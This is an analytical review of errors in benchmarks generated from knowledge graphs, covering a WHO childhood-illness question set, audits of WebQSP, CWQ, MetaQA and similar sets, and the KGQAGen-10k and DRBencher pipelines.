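The physician who built the graph also reviewed all 432 questions, checking the accuracy of the key, the suitability of the distractors for the child's age and the clarity of the wording. The paper's description of this review gives no error rate. It does print one sample of each question type, and the booklet is public, so anyone can compare them:

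| Sample question, shortened | Answer key | Comparison with the booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Likely symptom of Very Severe Disease, age 2 years | Convulsions | A valid sign |
| Likely condition of a child with convulsions, 21 months | Very Severe Disease | Valid, but two distractors are possible too |
| Treatment for Very Severe Disease, 21 months | First dose of intramuscular antibiotics | Valid, but the line comes from the section on young infants |
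| Follow-up for Some Dehydration, age 3 years | 2 days if not improving | Wrong: 5 days if not improving |
| Severity of Very Severe Disease, 13 months | Severe | Valid, but the question contains the answer |

The answer key for the follow-up question is wrong. It gives two days, which is WHO's rule for infants under two months. The rule for older children is five days, but "follow-up in 5 days" is one of the distractors, so a model that has learned the booklet's rules would probably choose it and be marked wrong.

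The treatment question also mixes up the age groups. Its keyed answer is still correct, because elsewhere in the booklet WHO recommends intramuscular antibiotics for older children whom a clinic refers urgently. But one distractor starts with a virological test "at age 4–6 weeks", and the child in the question is 21 months old. Age matching should have excluded that distractor.

One likely cause is that seven conditions, including Very Severe Disease and Some Dehydration, have the same name in both age sections of the booklet. If the graph or the program merges the two versions, older children get the infants' edges too. There is some support for this in the appendix, which lists 25 basic questions for Very Severe Disease in children over two months. The booklet's row for that age has at most five signs and six treatments, so two questions per sign, one per treatment and one for severity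 would give at most 17.

If this explanation is right, the physician may have copied every line correctly. The questions would still be false, because they apply edges that are true of some children to others. Medical expertise doesn't prevent that kind of error, although the later review of the questions could have caught it.

The booklet isn't entirely consistent either. One chart says a child with uncomplicated severe acute malnutrition should return after 7 days, while a later summary of return visits says 14. Lundin and colleagues argue that relying on a single expert matters less because the guideline's rules are deterministic, but these two rules conflict, so someone has to choose between them.

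Some of the edges are probably also out of date. WHO's *Management of the sick young infant aged up to 2 months* (2019) replaced the infant section of the 2014 booklet, which Lundin and colleagues used for their graph. Under the 2014 rules, any infant with fast breathing has Very Severe Disease and needs urgent referral. The 2019 edition includes outpatient treatment for infants aged 7–59 days whose fast breathing is a sign of pneumonia. A question about such a baby could penalise a model for following the newer rules. According to the appendix, 62 of the 438 basic questions concern infants under two months, so this could affect up to a seventh of the test. The program can generate new questions in moments, but a physician has to recode the charts first.

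### True answers among the distractors

The published formula for choosing distractors has a flaw of its own. For a treatment question, let Cα be all the conditions in the child's age range, and let N(c) be the treatments that the graph records for condition c. The program draws three distractors from the pool

P = ⋃ N(c) \ {correct answer}, for all c in Cα

which contains every treatment for that age range except the one in the answer key. If the condition in the question has other treatments, they stay in the pool.

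Most conditions have several recommended treatments. For a local bacterial infection in a young infant, WHO lists an oral antibiotic, home care, and teaching the mother to treat the infection. A question where the antibiotic is the correct answer could include home care as a wrong answer, even though the WHO booklet recommends both.

The risk is easy to calculate. If the pool has N treatments and m of them are also correct, the chance of drawing at least one among three distractors is

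1 − [(N − m)(N − m − 1)(N − m − 2)] / [N(N − 1)(N − 2)]

With three other correct treatments in a pool of 83, this comes to 10.6%. This is the largest possible pool, because the graph has 84 treatments and the program removes one. Matching the distractors by age makes the pool smaller, which raises the chance. The appendix gives a pool of 60 for Very Severe Disease in older children. The booklet lists six treatments for this condition, so five others are correct and the chance is 23%. For local bacterial infection, with two other correct treatments in a pool of 18, the chance is 31%.

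These risks follow from the formula as printed, and the released program may contain checks that the formula leaves out. The convulsions question gives some reason to think the problem is real. Its correct answer is Very Severe Disease. One distractor is an ordinary cough or cold, and the other two are the most serious classifications in the cough chart ("Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease") and in the fever chart for areas without malaria.

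The booklet treats convulsions as a general danger sign. Any child with a danger sign has Very Severe Disease, so the keyed answer is the best one. But a danger sign also leads to the serious cough classification if the child has a cough, and to the serious fever classification if the child has a fever and lives in an area without malaria. The question doesn't mention a cough or a fever, so it doesn't rule them out. The cough option also contains the name of the correct answer.

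If the graph links convulsions to both of these classifications, the program drew two recorded answers as distractors, which the formula allows. If it doesn't, the graph is missing edges that the booklet supports.

The wording adds to the confusion. An `INDICATES` edge means that a sign is enough to classify a child or helps to do so, but the template's questions are about what the child is "most likely" to have, which depends on frequency. In the reverse question, about the likely symptom of Very Severe Disease, one distractor is a weight-for-height measurement that seems to come from the row for children without malnutrition. More very sick children probably have a measurement in that range than have convulsions, so a literal reader could choose the distractor.

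As with the rivers that flow into the Marn, the remedy is to exclude every recorded answer from the pool, not only the one in the key. But this wouldn't have fixed the follow-up question. The graph has 15 follow-up nodes, although the charts use only seven different numbers of days, so "follow-up in 5 days" and "follow-up in 5 days if not improving" are probably separate nodes. Excluding one would leave the other in the pool.

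### How five models scored

Lundin and colleagues tested three proprietary models, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and MedGemma-4B, a small model with medical training. The figure after each ± sign is half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

| Accuracy, % | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | o4-mini | GPT-OSS-20B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom → condition | 80.5 ± 7.1 | 79.7 ± 7.2 | 81.4 ± 7.0 | 71.2 ± 8.1 | 64.4 ± 8.5 |
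| Condition → symptom | 73.7 ± 7.8 | 78.0 ± 7.4 | 74.6 ± 7.8 | 68.6 ± 8.3 | 50.0 ± 8.9 |
| Condition → treatment | 68.5 ± 7.9 | 67.7 ± 7.9 | 63.9 ± 8.2 | 50.0 ± 8.5 | 44.6 ± 8.4 |
| Condition → follow-up | 62.1 ± 16.6 | 51.7 ± 17.1 | 58.6 ± 16.9 | 44.8 ± 17.0 | 41.4 ± 16.9 |
| Condition → severity | 54.0 ± 15.3 | 54.0 ± 15.3 | 59.5 ± 15.1 | 54.0 ± 15.3 | 46.0 ± 15.3 |
| Overall | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 71.0 ± 4.3 | 61.0 ± 4.6 | 51.0 ± 4.7 |

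Random guessing would score 25%. The three proprietary models are indistinguishable overall, and the two smaller models do clearly worse. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if the questions were independent, but two questions can come from the same edge.

MedGemma-4B came last, so Lundin and colleagues suggest that size and general reasoning may matter more than medical training. The test can't separate the effect of size from that of medical training, because the only medical model is also the smallest open model.

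The paper also concludes that models recognise symptoms better than they recommend treatments. All five models do score lower on treatments, but the distractors may be part of the reason. If 15% of the treatment questions had a second correct treatment among the distractors, and a model picked it half the time, the model would lose about 7 points. That is more than half of the 12-point gap between symptom → condition and treatment questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The symptom questions have similar flaws, though, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if both sets were corrected.

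GPT-OSS-20B trails the proprietary models by 10 points overall, but it got 20 of the 37 severity questions right, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The o4-mini model got 22.

One explanation is that the graph has four levels of severity, "severe", "moderate", "mild" and "none", while the booklet has three colours. The physician must have added a distinction that isn't in the colours, most likely by splitting the green rows, such as "cough or cold" and "no dehydration", into "mild" and "none". Even a model that had memorised the booklet could therefore have to guess which severity the physician assigned.

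The severe conditions should be easy by comparison. The booklet has about ten pink classifications, and nearly all of them have "severe" in their names. If a model gets those ten right and scores 20 of 37 overall, it has answered only 10 of the other 27 correctly.

Neither the sample questions nor the instructions to the model mention WHO or IMCI. The prompt only tells the model that it is a medical expert answering questions about childhood illness. National guidelines can differ from WHO's, which Lundin and colleagues give as a reason custom tests are necessary. A model that follows another guideline could therefore give a medically sound answer and still get no credit. Adding "according to the WHO's 2014 IMCI booklet" to each question would make clear which rules apply.

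The paper reports no human baseline. Scores from health workers trained in IMCI would help show whether the severity questions are also hard for people or whether the answer key is arbitrary.

### One follow-up template with very low scores

Lundin and colleagues also compared accuracy across the question templates. The template asking when a child should "return for follow-up" had the lowest accuracy for every model, between 14% and 57%. One symptom template had some of the highest, between 50% and 90%. They conclude that phrasing affects performance independently of the clinical relationship being tested.

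This comparison is weak evidence that phrasing matters, although Cao and colleagues found with LAMA that it can. The benchmark has 29 follow-up questions and four templates, so each template probably accounts for about seven questions. If so, 14% is one correct answer and 57% is four. For one out of seven, the 95% interval by the same method runs from 3% to 51%.

The low scores may also come from the conditions in those seven questions. If each edge appears in only one template, as the question counts suggest, the templates differ in content as well as wording. Two or three wrong answer keys like the one for Some Dehydration would lower every model's score on that template, however clear the wording. To isolate the effect of wording, the team would need to use the same edges in all four templates, which would take only 116 questions for 29 edges.

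Using several templates is still sensible, because an awkward sentence then affects only some of the questions. But averaging over templates doesn't correct for a wrong edge, which gives every question built from that edge the wrong answer key.

### Who is responsible for an error

Lundin and colleagues divide responsibility for errors among the graph's author, the operator who deploys a model and the model's developer. Under this division, the graph's author would be responsible for a miscopied follow-up interval, and the developer would be responsible for a wrong answer to a sound question. An operator who chooses a model for a clinic based on its score would have to check that the test matches the rules the clinic follows, including WHO's 2019 changes for young infants.

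The source of the wrong answer key for Some Dehydration is harder to identify. If the physician recorded two days for older children, the mistake was the physician's. If the physician recorded both intervals correctly and a program failed to preserve the ages, the error is in the software that connects the graph to the questions.

Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that only one expert built the graph, so they could not measure agreement between annotators as Liang and colleagues did for K12-KGraph. The same expert then reviewed the questions, so a misreading of a chart could easily have gone unnoticed in both steps. Lundin and colleagues call for independent validation by other clinicians with IMCI experience. The 29 follow-up questions would be a good place to start, since a clinician could compare them all with the booklet in an afternoon and find out how often the program confuses infants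 with older children.

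## Question sets over Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata: an audit, and KGQAGen-10k as a response

Most question sets drawn from knowledge graphs use public graphs that are far too big for a few experts to check. The usual choices are Freebase, Wikidata and DBpedia, a graph that programs extract from Wikipedia. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inspected more than 1,000 items from 16 such sets by hand and found that, on average, only 57% had a correct answer.

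The two most popular sets, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), scored 52% and 49%. Researchers mainly use them to test systems that fetch edges from a graph and pass them to a language model, an approach known as KG-RAG. Nearly 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 used one or both sets, and the 2026 method *TRACE* still uses both.

### What the auditors counted as an error

Zhang and colleagues drew 300 random test items from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the others. Two annotators who knew the field judged every item independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the answer was factually correct, whether the question was clear and, for sets that came with queries, whether the query was faithful.

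Some answers never matched their question. WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others were out of date, such as Ollanta Humala for "Who is the president of Peru now?" He left office in 2016. The annotators also rejected answer keys that omitted valid answers. One question in Dynamic-KGQA asks for an American actress known for a film in which she also acted. The key lists only Lindsay Lohan, although Barbra Streisand, Angelina Jolie and many others qualify.

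The annotators checked items against the facts as of 2025, which is a much harder test than the K12-Bench spot check, where reviewers compared items with the graph. An answer key that matches Freebase exactly still fails if Freebase is wrong or outdated.

They also flagged vague and trivial questions, but it isn't clear how much this affected the percentages. Triviality apparently didn't lower the scores, because FreebaseQA got 98.7% even though Zhang and colleagues call many of its questions overly simple. Ambiguity may have lowered them, since a question like "What does George Wilson do for a living?" has no right answer without specifying which George Wilson. The paper gives examples of every kind of fault but no counts, and it doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed before their discussions.

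### The results, sorted by where the answers came from

Samples of 60 leave a lot of uncertainty. If 30 of 60 items are correct, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 62%. The table gives a 95% interval for each result and groups the sets by how their makers obtained the answers.

| Origin of the answer key | Question set | Graph | Correct, % | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People supplied the answer | FreebaseQA | Freebase | 98.7 | 91–100 |
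| | ComplexQuestions | Freebase | 63.3 | 51–74 |
| People wrote a query to fit a question | QALD-9-Plus | DBpedia, Wikidata | 63.3 | 51–74 |
| | QALD-9 | DBpedia | 61.7 | 49–73 |
| | WebQSP | Freebase | 52.0 | 42–62 |
| Graph pattern first, wording later | CFQ | Freebase | 71.7 | 59–81 |
| | GraphQuestions | Freebase | 70.0 | 57–80 |
| | KQA Pro | Freebase extract, Wikidata | 66.7 | 54–77 |
| | CSQA | Wikidata | 65.0 | 52–76 |
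| | CWQ | Freebase | 49.3 | 44–55 |
| | SimpleDBpediaQA | DBpedia | 43.3 | 32–56 |
| | LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | DBpedia, Wikidata | 38.3 | 27–51 |
| | GrailQA | Freebase | 30.0 | 20–43 |
| | MetaQA | WikiMovies | 20.0 | 12–32 |
| A language model chose the answer | Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 45.0 | 33–58 |

A few of the published numbers are inconsistent. The 15 rows average 55.9%, not 57%. MetaQA has 20% in the paper's table but 25% in its text, which would be 12 or 15 correct items out of 60. FreebaseQA's 98.67% is impossible with 60 items, since 59 correct answers would give 98.33%, but it would fit 148 out of 150. These discrepancies matter little compared with the sampling error, which already makes it pointless to rank the sets between 60% and 72%.

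The nine sets that started from a pattern in the graph are the closest to the graph-derived items described so far, and they average about 50%. The auditors judged questions, answers and queries but not answer options, so false distractors don't affect these results. The results still depend on whether the edges are true and complete and whether the wording is faithful to them. Completeness matters more than usual because the scoring counts any answer missing from the key as wrong.

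### Answers supplied by people

FreebaseQA collected trivia questions with their answers, searched Freebase for matching edges, and had annotators confirm the matches. Quiz writers usually choose questions with exactly one answer, so other gaps in the graph rarely matter. But answers can still go out of date. For example, the listed answer to a question about who is "currently" creative director at Chanel is Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019.

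The drawback is that trivia is easy for language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, answering without the graph, matched the key exactly 90.4% of the time.

People write less accurate answer keys when a question has many answers. For WebQuestions, an older set, paid crowd workers looked up the answers on Freebase's website. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, checked 50 of those questions and found that 66% had a completely correct answer key. Only six of the 14 questions with several answers had one.

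### Queries written to fit a question

Yih and colleagues built WebQSP to fix this. They kept the questions from WebQuestions, which came from Google's search suggestions, and had five annotators who knew Freebase build a query for each by choosing from a menu. For "who voiced meg on family guy?", they would pick the character Meg Griffin, then the relation to an actor, then filters for the series and for voice roles. The program turned these choices into a query, which retrieved the actors' names from Freebase.

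In a trial on 50 questions, an expert needed 21 seconds per question with this tool and 82 seconds to list the answers by hand. The queries gave a completely correct answer key 94% of the time.

Annotators were told to write a query that would give the right answers "if the KB [knowledge base, here Freebase] is complete and correct". They were therefore responsible for the wording, but not for whether Freebase's edges were true and complete. Much of the gap between 94% in 2016 and 52% in 2025 probably comes from those two conditions, though the 94% is for one expert's work, not the finished set.

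Some questions are also poorly worded or don't match their answer keys. For "When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?", the key is 1984, the year of his debut, instead of 1995. Some search queries have no good answer, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" Another question is about "the book" written by Charles Darwin, although its key has 153 entries, 94 of them distinct.

Annotators wrote both the questions and the queries for the two QALD sets, but mismatches still occurred. For "Who is the daughter of Bill Clinton married to?", the listed answer is Chelsea Clinton, which is one edge short of the correct answer, her husband.

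### Wording added to a query afterwards

GrailQA is the largest careful attempt to work in the other direction. In *Beyond I.I.D*, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) had a program generate queries over Freebase with up to four relations. Graduate students threw out those no real person would ask, wrote a question for each of the rest and checked one another's work. Crowd workers then paraphrased the questions, and other workers voted on whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. This produced 64,331 questions.

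Gu and colleagues also measured how well the wording matched the queries. In a sample of 100 queries, three questions didn't match, mostly because the student had misread the direction of a relation. Of 576 paraphrases, 12 didn't match their question. They put the overall error rate at 5.6%.

Zhang and colleagues rejected 70% of their GrailQA sample. If the earlier estimate is roughly right, unfaithful wording accounts for only a small part of the rejections. The rest must come from problems in Freebase or from questions too vague to have a definite answer.

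For example, "What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene?" has only one answer, *Darwinius masillae*, because Freebase recorded few other fossils. GrailQA's 3,463 counting questions are even more fragile, because one missing edge is enough to make a count wrong. GrailQA's answer key gives the number of mystery plays as 1. The students were asked whether a person might pose such a question, not whether Freebase lists every mystery play.

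CWQ started from WebQSP's queries. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, wanted hard questions that a system could break into simple ones and answer with a search engine, so the answer keys also needed to be true outside Freebase. A program added conditions to each query and produced clumsy English, which crowd workers rewrote.

CWQ inherits WebQSP's mistakes, and these could account for most of its faults, since its score is only 2.7 points lower, well within sampling error. But it also has some of its own. One question is about the time zone of a place whose time zone is Central Western, so it contains its own answer, yet the answer key lists three forms of government. Central Western is an Australian time zone, so the original question was probably about Australia's political system, and the rewriting lost that part.

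KQA Pro has a milder problem. Its answer to "What city's population is 6,690,432?" is Dalian, which can be true only for one count in one year.

### How MetaQA merged its films

MetaQA has the lowest score, and its faults are the best understood. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017), which introduced MetaQA, defines each question type as a path through a graph of films. For example, the path from a film to its director, then to the director's other films and their release years, gives "When did the films release whose directors also directed Date Movie?"

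Gao, Fodor and Kifer (2019), in *Querying Knowledge via Multi-Hop English Questions*, recomputed the answers from the same graph with a logic program. They found that 21% of the two-step test questions and 56% of the three-step ones had answer keys that didn't match the graph.

Most of the errors come from films that share a title. The graph contains three films called *Jane Eyre*, which MetaQA treats as one. If one actor appeared in the first and another in the second, the answer key lists them as co-stars, even though each edge is true of a different film. The WHO childhood illness test probably has the same fault, merging infants' and older children's conditions that share a name. A longer path passes through more titles, which helps explain why three-step questions do so much worse.

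Gao and colleagues note that the graph file contains enough information to distinguish the films, so the mistake arose when the makers computed the answers. They released a corrected version.

Zhang and colleagues quote a MetaQA question that seems to have this fault, although they criticize it for another reason. It is about the release dates of films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby*, and they object that the answer key lacks a film from 2023. The key also includes 1948, the year the director, Roman Polanski, turned 15. David Lean made an *Oliver Twist* in 1948 and Polanski made one in 2005, so the date probably comes from treating the two films as one.

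The errors that Gao and colleagues found affect about 29% of the whole test set, assuming the one-step questions have none, whereas the auditors rejected 75–80% of their sample. Missing films probably explain much of the difference, because many MetaQA questions require a complete list, which goes out of date as directors make new films.

### When a language model chooses the answer

*Dynamic-KGQA* (Dammu, Naidu and Shah, 2025) is designed to produce fresh questions for every test, so that models can't memorise them. Its program finds the entities in a short Wikipedia text, looks up their neighbours in YAGO, a cleaned-up graph derived from Wikidata, and trims the result to a small connected subgraph. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the subgraph and writes a question, an answer and the path of edges that leads to the answer.

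A program then checks that every edge on the path exists. Three smaller models must also all agree that the question is well formed and doesn't contain its own answer, and that the answer is supported and adequate. Only 45% of the audited items were correct.

Claude picks one answer, and the path check confirms that YAGO supports it but doesn't look for others. The key can therefore omit answers that have the same support in the graph, which is probably how Lindsay Lohan became the only acceptable actress. The three judges were supposed to reject inadequate answers, but they accepted this one.

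A question's wording may also not match its path in the graph. One question is about an actor from *The Hospital* who was born in the same country as Albert Einstein. The listed answer is George C. Scott, an American. Einstein was born in Germany but later became a US citizen, so the path may have used citizenship instead of country of birth.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself gave the keyed answer only 25% of the time without the graph. GPT-4o scored 28% even with a tool for exploring YAGO. Dammu and colleagues suggest that scores are lower than on older sets because models haven't seen these questions. Keys that accept only one of many valid answers would also lower scores.

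### What a frozen graph does to an answer key

WebQSP uses the last version of Freebase, from 9 August 2015. Humala was president of Peru on that date, so the edge naming him as president was true. He left office on 28 July 2016, so the answer key was already out of date when Yih and colleagues presented WebQSP at a conference that opened ten days later.

Answers to questions containing "now" obviously go out of date, but so can answers about any relation that can change. WebQSP still gives Lamar Odom as Khloé Kardashian's husband, although they divorced in 2016. Lists and counts become incomplete as new films, books and office-holders appear.

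Yih and colleagues saw stored queries as a protection against outdated answers, because rerunning a query after the graph changes gives a new answer key. Their example was "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" Rerunning queries helps only while people maintain the graph. On the final version of Freebase, the query for Peru's president will always return Humala.

Outdated answer keys also distort comparisons between systems. A program that looks up the answer in Freebase finds Humala and is marked correct, while a model that names the current president is marked wrong. The advantage of having access to Freebase grows as the graph ages, so studies that use WebQSP to show the benefit of retrieval may overstate it.

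Adding a date would fix many of these items. For example, the answer to "Who was president of Peru in August 2015?" doesn't change from year to year. But a date wouldn't fix an item whose answer list was already incomplete in 2015.

### How KGQAGen builds a question

Zhang and colleagues responded to the audit with KGQAGen, a program that builds questions from Wikidata with the help of language models. They used it to make KGQAGen-10k, a benchmark of 10,787 items.

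The program starts with a seed entity, such as the Nobel Prize, from Wikipedia's list of vital articles. It samples about 15 of the seed's neighbours in Wikidata, such as the Nobel Peace Prize, Alfred Nobel and Norway, and passes the edges to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 checks whether these edges can support a specific question that takes at least two steps. If they can't, it names the entities worth exploring. The prompt tells it to favour specific entities, such as the Nobel Peace Prize over Norway. The program samples another 10 to 15 neighbours of each chosen entity, and GPT-4.1 repeats the check. Exploring only the chosen entities keeps the subgraph small, since adding every neighbour for a few steps would bring in thousands of nodes.

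Once the subgraph is rich enough, GPT-4.1 writes four things in one go: a question, its answers, the few edges that support them and a SPARQL query. In the example from Zhang and colleagues' conference poster, the question is which Nobel Peace Prize nominee was born in Oberlauda and also founded the International Volapük Academy. The answer is Johann Martin Schleyer. (Volapük is an invented language.) The query looks like this:

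`(?x, nominated for, Nobel Peace Prize)`, `(International Volapük Academy, founded by, ?x)` and `(?x, place of birth, Oberlauda)`.

The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the results with GPT-4.1's answers. If they match, it keeps the item. Otherwise, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the query and the program tries again, up to three times. If the results still don't match, it discards the item.

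KGQAGen produced 15,451 candidates from 16,000 seeds and kept 70% of them. According to the poster, 98% of the items have two to five steps, but more steps don't necessarily make a question harder. For example, anyone who knows who founded the Volapük academy can answer the Schleyer question without using the other two conditions.

### What a matching answer proves

A match proves that the query returned GPT-4.1's answer when run on Wikidata that day, which rules out broken queries and answers with no support in the graph.

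If the two sets of answers must be identical, the check also rules out answer keys that are shorter than Wikidata's list. This is the main advance over Dynamic-KGQA. GPT-4.1 receives only a sample of the edges, but the query engine searches all of them. For the question about the actress, the query would have returned a long list of names, and the program would have discarded the question.

But the program never compares the question with the query. GPT-4.1 writes both, so if it misreads a relation, the same error can appear in both. In the river graph, for example, GPT-4.1 might read "lies on" as "lies at the source of". It would then write the question "Which town lies at the source of the Iven?", the answer Kelby and the query `(?x, lies on, Iven)`. The engine would return Kelby, the answers would match, and the item would pass even though its answer is wrong.

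The check also misses wrong and missing edges, because the query runs on the same graph that GPT-4.1 reads. Missing edges are less likely to affect the answer when a question has several conditions. For example, Wikidata may lack dozens of Peace Prize nominees, but a missing nominee changes the answer key for the Schleyer question only if that person also founded the academy.

### The eleven faulty items

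Zhang and colleagues checked 300 random items from KGQAGen-10k using the audit's protocol and found 289 correct, or 96.3%. The 95% interval is 94% to 98%, which implies roughly 200 to 700 faulty items in the whole set.

This is a big improvement on the older sets, though the comparison slightly favors KGQAGen-10k. Its makers did the checking, and its copy of Wikidata was only weeks or months old, while Freebase had been frozen for a decade. However, two of the 11 faults were questions that gave away their own answers, which does not necessarily make the answer key wrong.

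Two more came from Wikidata. In one, the graph wrongly lists "flow measurement", which is a task, as a product of the company Sage Metering, so the query returned the company.

In most of the other seven, the question doesn't fit its answer key. One is about the artist behind a work showing the transit of Mercury, but the key is the painting, *Mercury Passing Before the Sun*, instead of the painter, Giacomo Balla. Another identifies a Costa Rican politician as the architect of the national stadium. Either Wikidata contains that edge by mistake or the query used a looser relation than the question did.

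Some keys contain the right answer along with several wrong ones. A question about the man who fathered Wu Yingxiong and led the Revolt of the Three Feudatories should have one answer, Wu Sangui. The key also lists the Kangxi Emperor, who put the revolt down, and both a dynasty and a kingdom. It looks like a list of everyone involved. Similarly, a question about which owner of the Shroud of Turin was a dynastic house has four answers, including a pope. (Zhang and colleagues' note on this item is wrong as well, since it describes the House of Savoy as an individual.)

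These keys are hard to explain under the rule in the main text, which requires the query to return exactly the answers GPT-4.1 gave. GPT-4.1 would have had to name the Kangxi Emperor as Wu Yingxiong's father. But the paper's appendix describes a weaker rule, which requires only one answer in common. Under that rule, GPT-4.1 could have named Wu Sangui alone, and a query missing most of its conditions could have returned all five names.

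The repair step makes missing conditions more likely. GPT-4o-mini receives a query that returned nothing, with instructions to make it return valid results, use only essential patterns and avoid filters where possible. Deleting a condition is often the easiest way to do that. The weaker rule lets these repairs through, whereas the exact rule would catch most of them because a looser query tends to return too many answers.

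Zhang and colleagues plan to add filters for self-answering questions, stricter checks on relations and types, and a test that each answer key is complete. They also suggest re-running the stored queries as Wikidata changes. Re-running them takes some upkeep even when a graph is still maintained. *GGC* (2026), which tests a method for correcting queries, had to drop 43 of the 513 test items in SciQA, a set of questions about research papers, because their stored queries would not run in the paper's test environment.

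### Scores with and without the right edges

In spring 2025, GPT-4.1 matched the answer key exactly on 47.4% of the KGQAGen-10k test questions without using the graph. Many of its other answers were right but phrased differently, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reconsider every answer that failed the exact match. This raised GPT-4.1's score to 57.0%. Exact matching also rejects correct answers in WebQSP, where "AUD" is the only accepted name for the Australian dollar.

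With the same lenient scoring, GPT-4o rose from 54.2% to 84.9% when it received the supporting edges. The best system that had to find the edges itself reached 60.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, which seems right.

Long answer keys partly explain the remaining 15 points. With the supporting edges, GPT-4o had 93% precision but only 85% recall, so it tended to omit answers more than add wrong ones. If the keys contain names missing from the supporting edges, as the weaker matching rule would allow, no model could find them all from those edges.

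### Rebuilding the graph from the text

KGQAGen has no step that checks the wording. Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) built one for *Semantic-KG* because they needed pairs of texts whose meaning they controlled to test whether software can tell if two texts mean the same thing.

Their program samples a subgraph from one of four graphs, which cover general knowledge, medicine, finance and biology. It also makes an altered copy by removing or replacing some nodes or edges. GPT-4o turns each version into a short text. Two texts from the same subgraph form a matching pair, while a text from the original and one from the altered copy form a mismatched pair.

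To check a text, GPT-4o first extracts its entities, then the relations between them, without seeing the original edges. A program compares the rebuilt edges with the originals, ignoring small differences such as capital letters and "the", and keeps the text only if the two sets are otherwise identical.

An annotator checked 100 of the surviving texts and judged 99 correct, meaning they conveyed their subgraph completely and added nothing. Half of those texts came from the altered subgraphs, many of which are deliberately false. One permitted alteration makes Elizabeth I the parent of Henry VIII instead of his child. A text that repeats this accurately counts as correct, so the 99% measures agreement with the subgraph, not factual accuracy.

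The check takes many calls to GPT-4o. Each text needs three, and Wei and colleagues used about 24,000 per dataset, or roughly 8,000 texts, to get 500 to 1,000 entries. The success rate drops for subgraphs with more than 12 edges. The texts that pass are also a little stiff, and two annotators agreed that 75 of the 100 sounded natural.

The check can also miss errors because the same model writes the text and reads it back, so it may make the same mistake both times. When reading, the model also has to choose from a list of the graph's relations. If it had turned "Kelby lies on the Iven" into "the Iven rises at Kelby", it would find no relation called "rises at" and might well choose "lies on". The rebuilt edge would match the original, and the false sentence would pass. Using a different model to read the text and letting it answer "none of these" would make this less likely.

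A version of the check could work for KGQAGen. A second model would see only the question and write its own query, and the program would keep the item only if both queries returned the same answers. For the question about Wu Yingxiong's father, a faithful second query should return only Wu Sangui, which doesn't match the five names in the key. The question about the transit of Mercury should also fail, because the second query would look for a painter. The Sage Metering item would still pass, since both queries would rely on the same wrong edge.

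## Answers computed from live data: DRBencher

*DRBENCHER* (2026), by Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian of IBM Research, tests deep research agents, which are language models that search the web and run code over many steps. A program computes each answer with a formula, using numbers from Wikidata and other databases, and a language model then writes a question to match. No graph contains the answer itself. Teachers checked the edges for K12-Bench beforehand, but nobody did this for DRBencher. Reviewers instead judged the finished questions and found faults in 86 of 354. The paper sorts these faults into five kinds, none of which is an arithmetic error.

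### From Mount Fuji to a finished question

The questions cover geography, history, biochemistry, finance and computer security. Wikidata supplies the facts that describe the entities in all five domains, and the numbers for geography and history. Company figures come from EDGAR, the database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Figures for molecules come from sources such as PubChem, and those for software flaws from sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database.

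Lee and colleagues use Mount Fuji as their running example. The program queries Wikidata for well-known mountains with a recorded elevation, and Fuji is one of the results. It then collects up to 20 two-edge chains that start at Fuji. One chain could be `(Mount Fuji, located in, Yamanashi Prefecture)` and `(Yamanashi Prefecture, capital, Kōfu)`.

Next, the program picks a formula that suits the available numbers. A city with a population and an area can get a question about density, and a mountain can get one about the boiling point of water at its summit. Fuji gets air pressure. One standard formula, which assumes the same temperature at every height, is

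p = 1013.25 · e^(−h/8435)

with the pressure p in hectopascals and the height h in metres. For Fuji's 3,776 metres, it gives about 648. Another standard formula, in which the air cools with height, gives about 635. The two results differ by about 2%, which is also the margin that DRBencher's scoring allows, so a question like this needs to state which formula to use.

Once the answer is fixed, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b turns each chain into a clue about the mountain. The pipeline checks that the edge behind the clue exists and that the relevant Wikipedia article supports it. At least three clues from three different chains must pass both checks. In a second call, the model combines them into a question that describes Fuji without naming it and asks for the pressure at the summit. An agent has to work out which mountain is meant, look up its height and calculate the pressure.

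The program then recomputes the answer, discards questions that contain the entity's name or the answer, and discards ambiguous ones. The paper calls all three checks programmatic, but it also lists validation among gpt-oss-120b's tasks, so the model probably judges whether a question is ambiguous.

These checks would not catch a wrong elevation. The comparison with Wikipedia covers the clues but not the numbers in the formula, and the recomputation uses the same stored elevation. Recomputing can catch a broken program, but if Wikidata wrongly listed Fuji's elevation as 3,376 metres, both runs would give the same wrong pressure.

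### How the difficulty filters keep faulty questions

The surviving questions then go through two difficulty tests. In the first, gpt-oss-120b answers each question ten times without tools. In the second, it answers ten more times with a browser, a Python interpreter and the databases for that domain. The program discards a question if at least half the answers in either test are within 5% of the answer key. A last filter removes questions that closely resemble others.

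Filtering for difficulty makes the benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of faulty questions. A model that reasons correctly will rarely match a wrong answer key, so a question with a wrong key looks difficult and stays in. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates have wrong keys and the model matches none of them. If the filters remove 70% of the 900 sound questions, 270 remain, and the faulty share rises from 10% to 27%.

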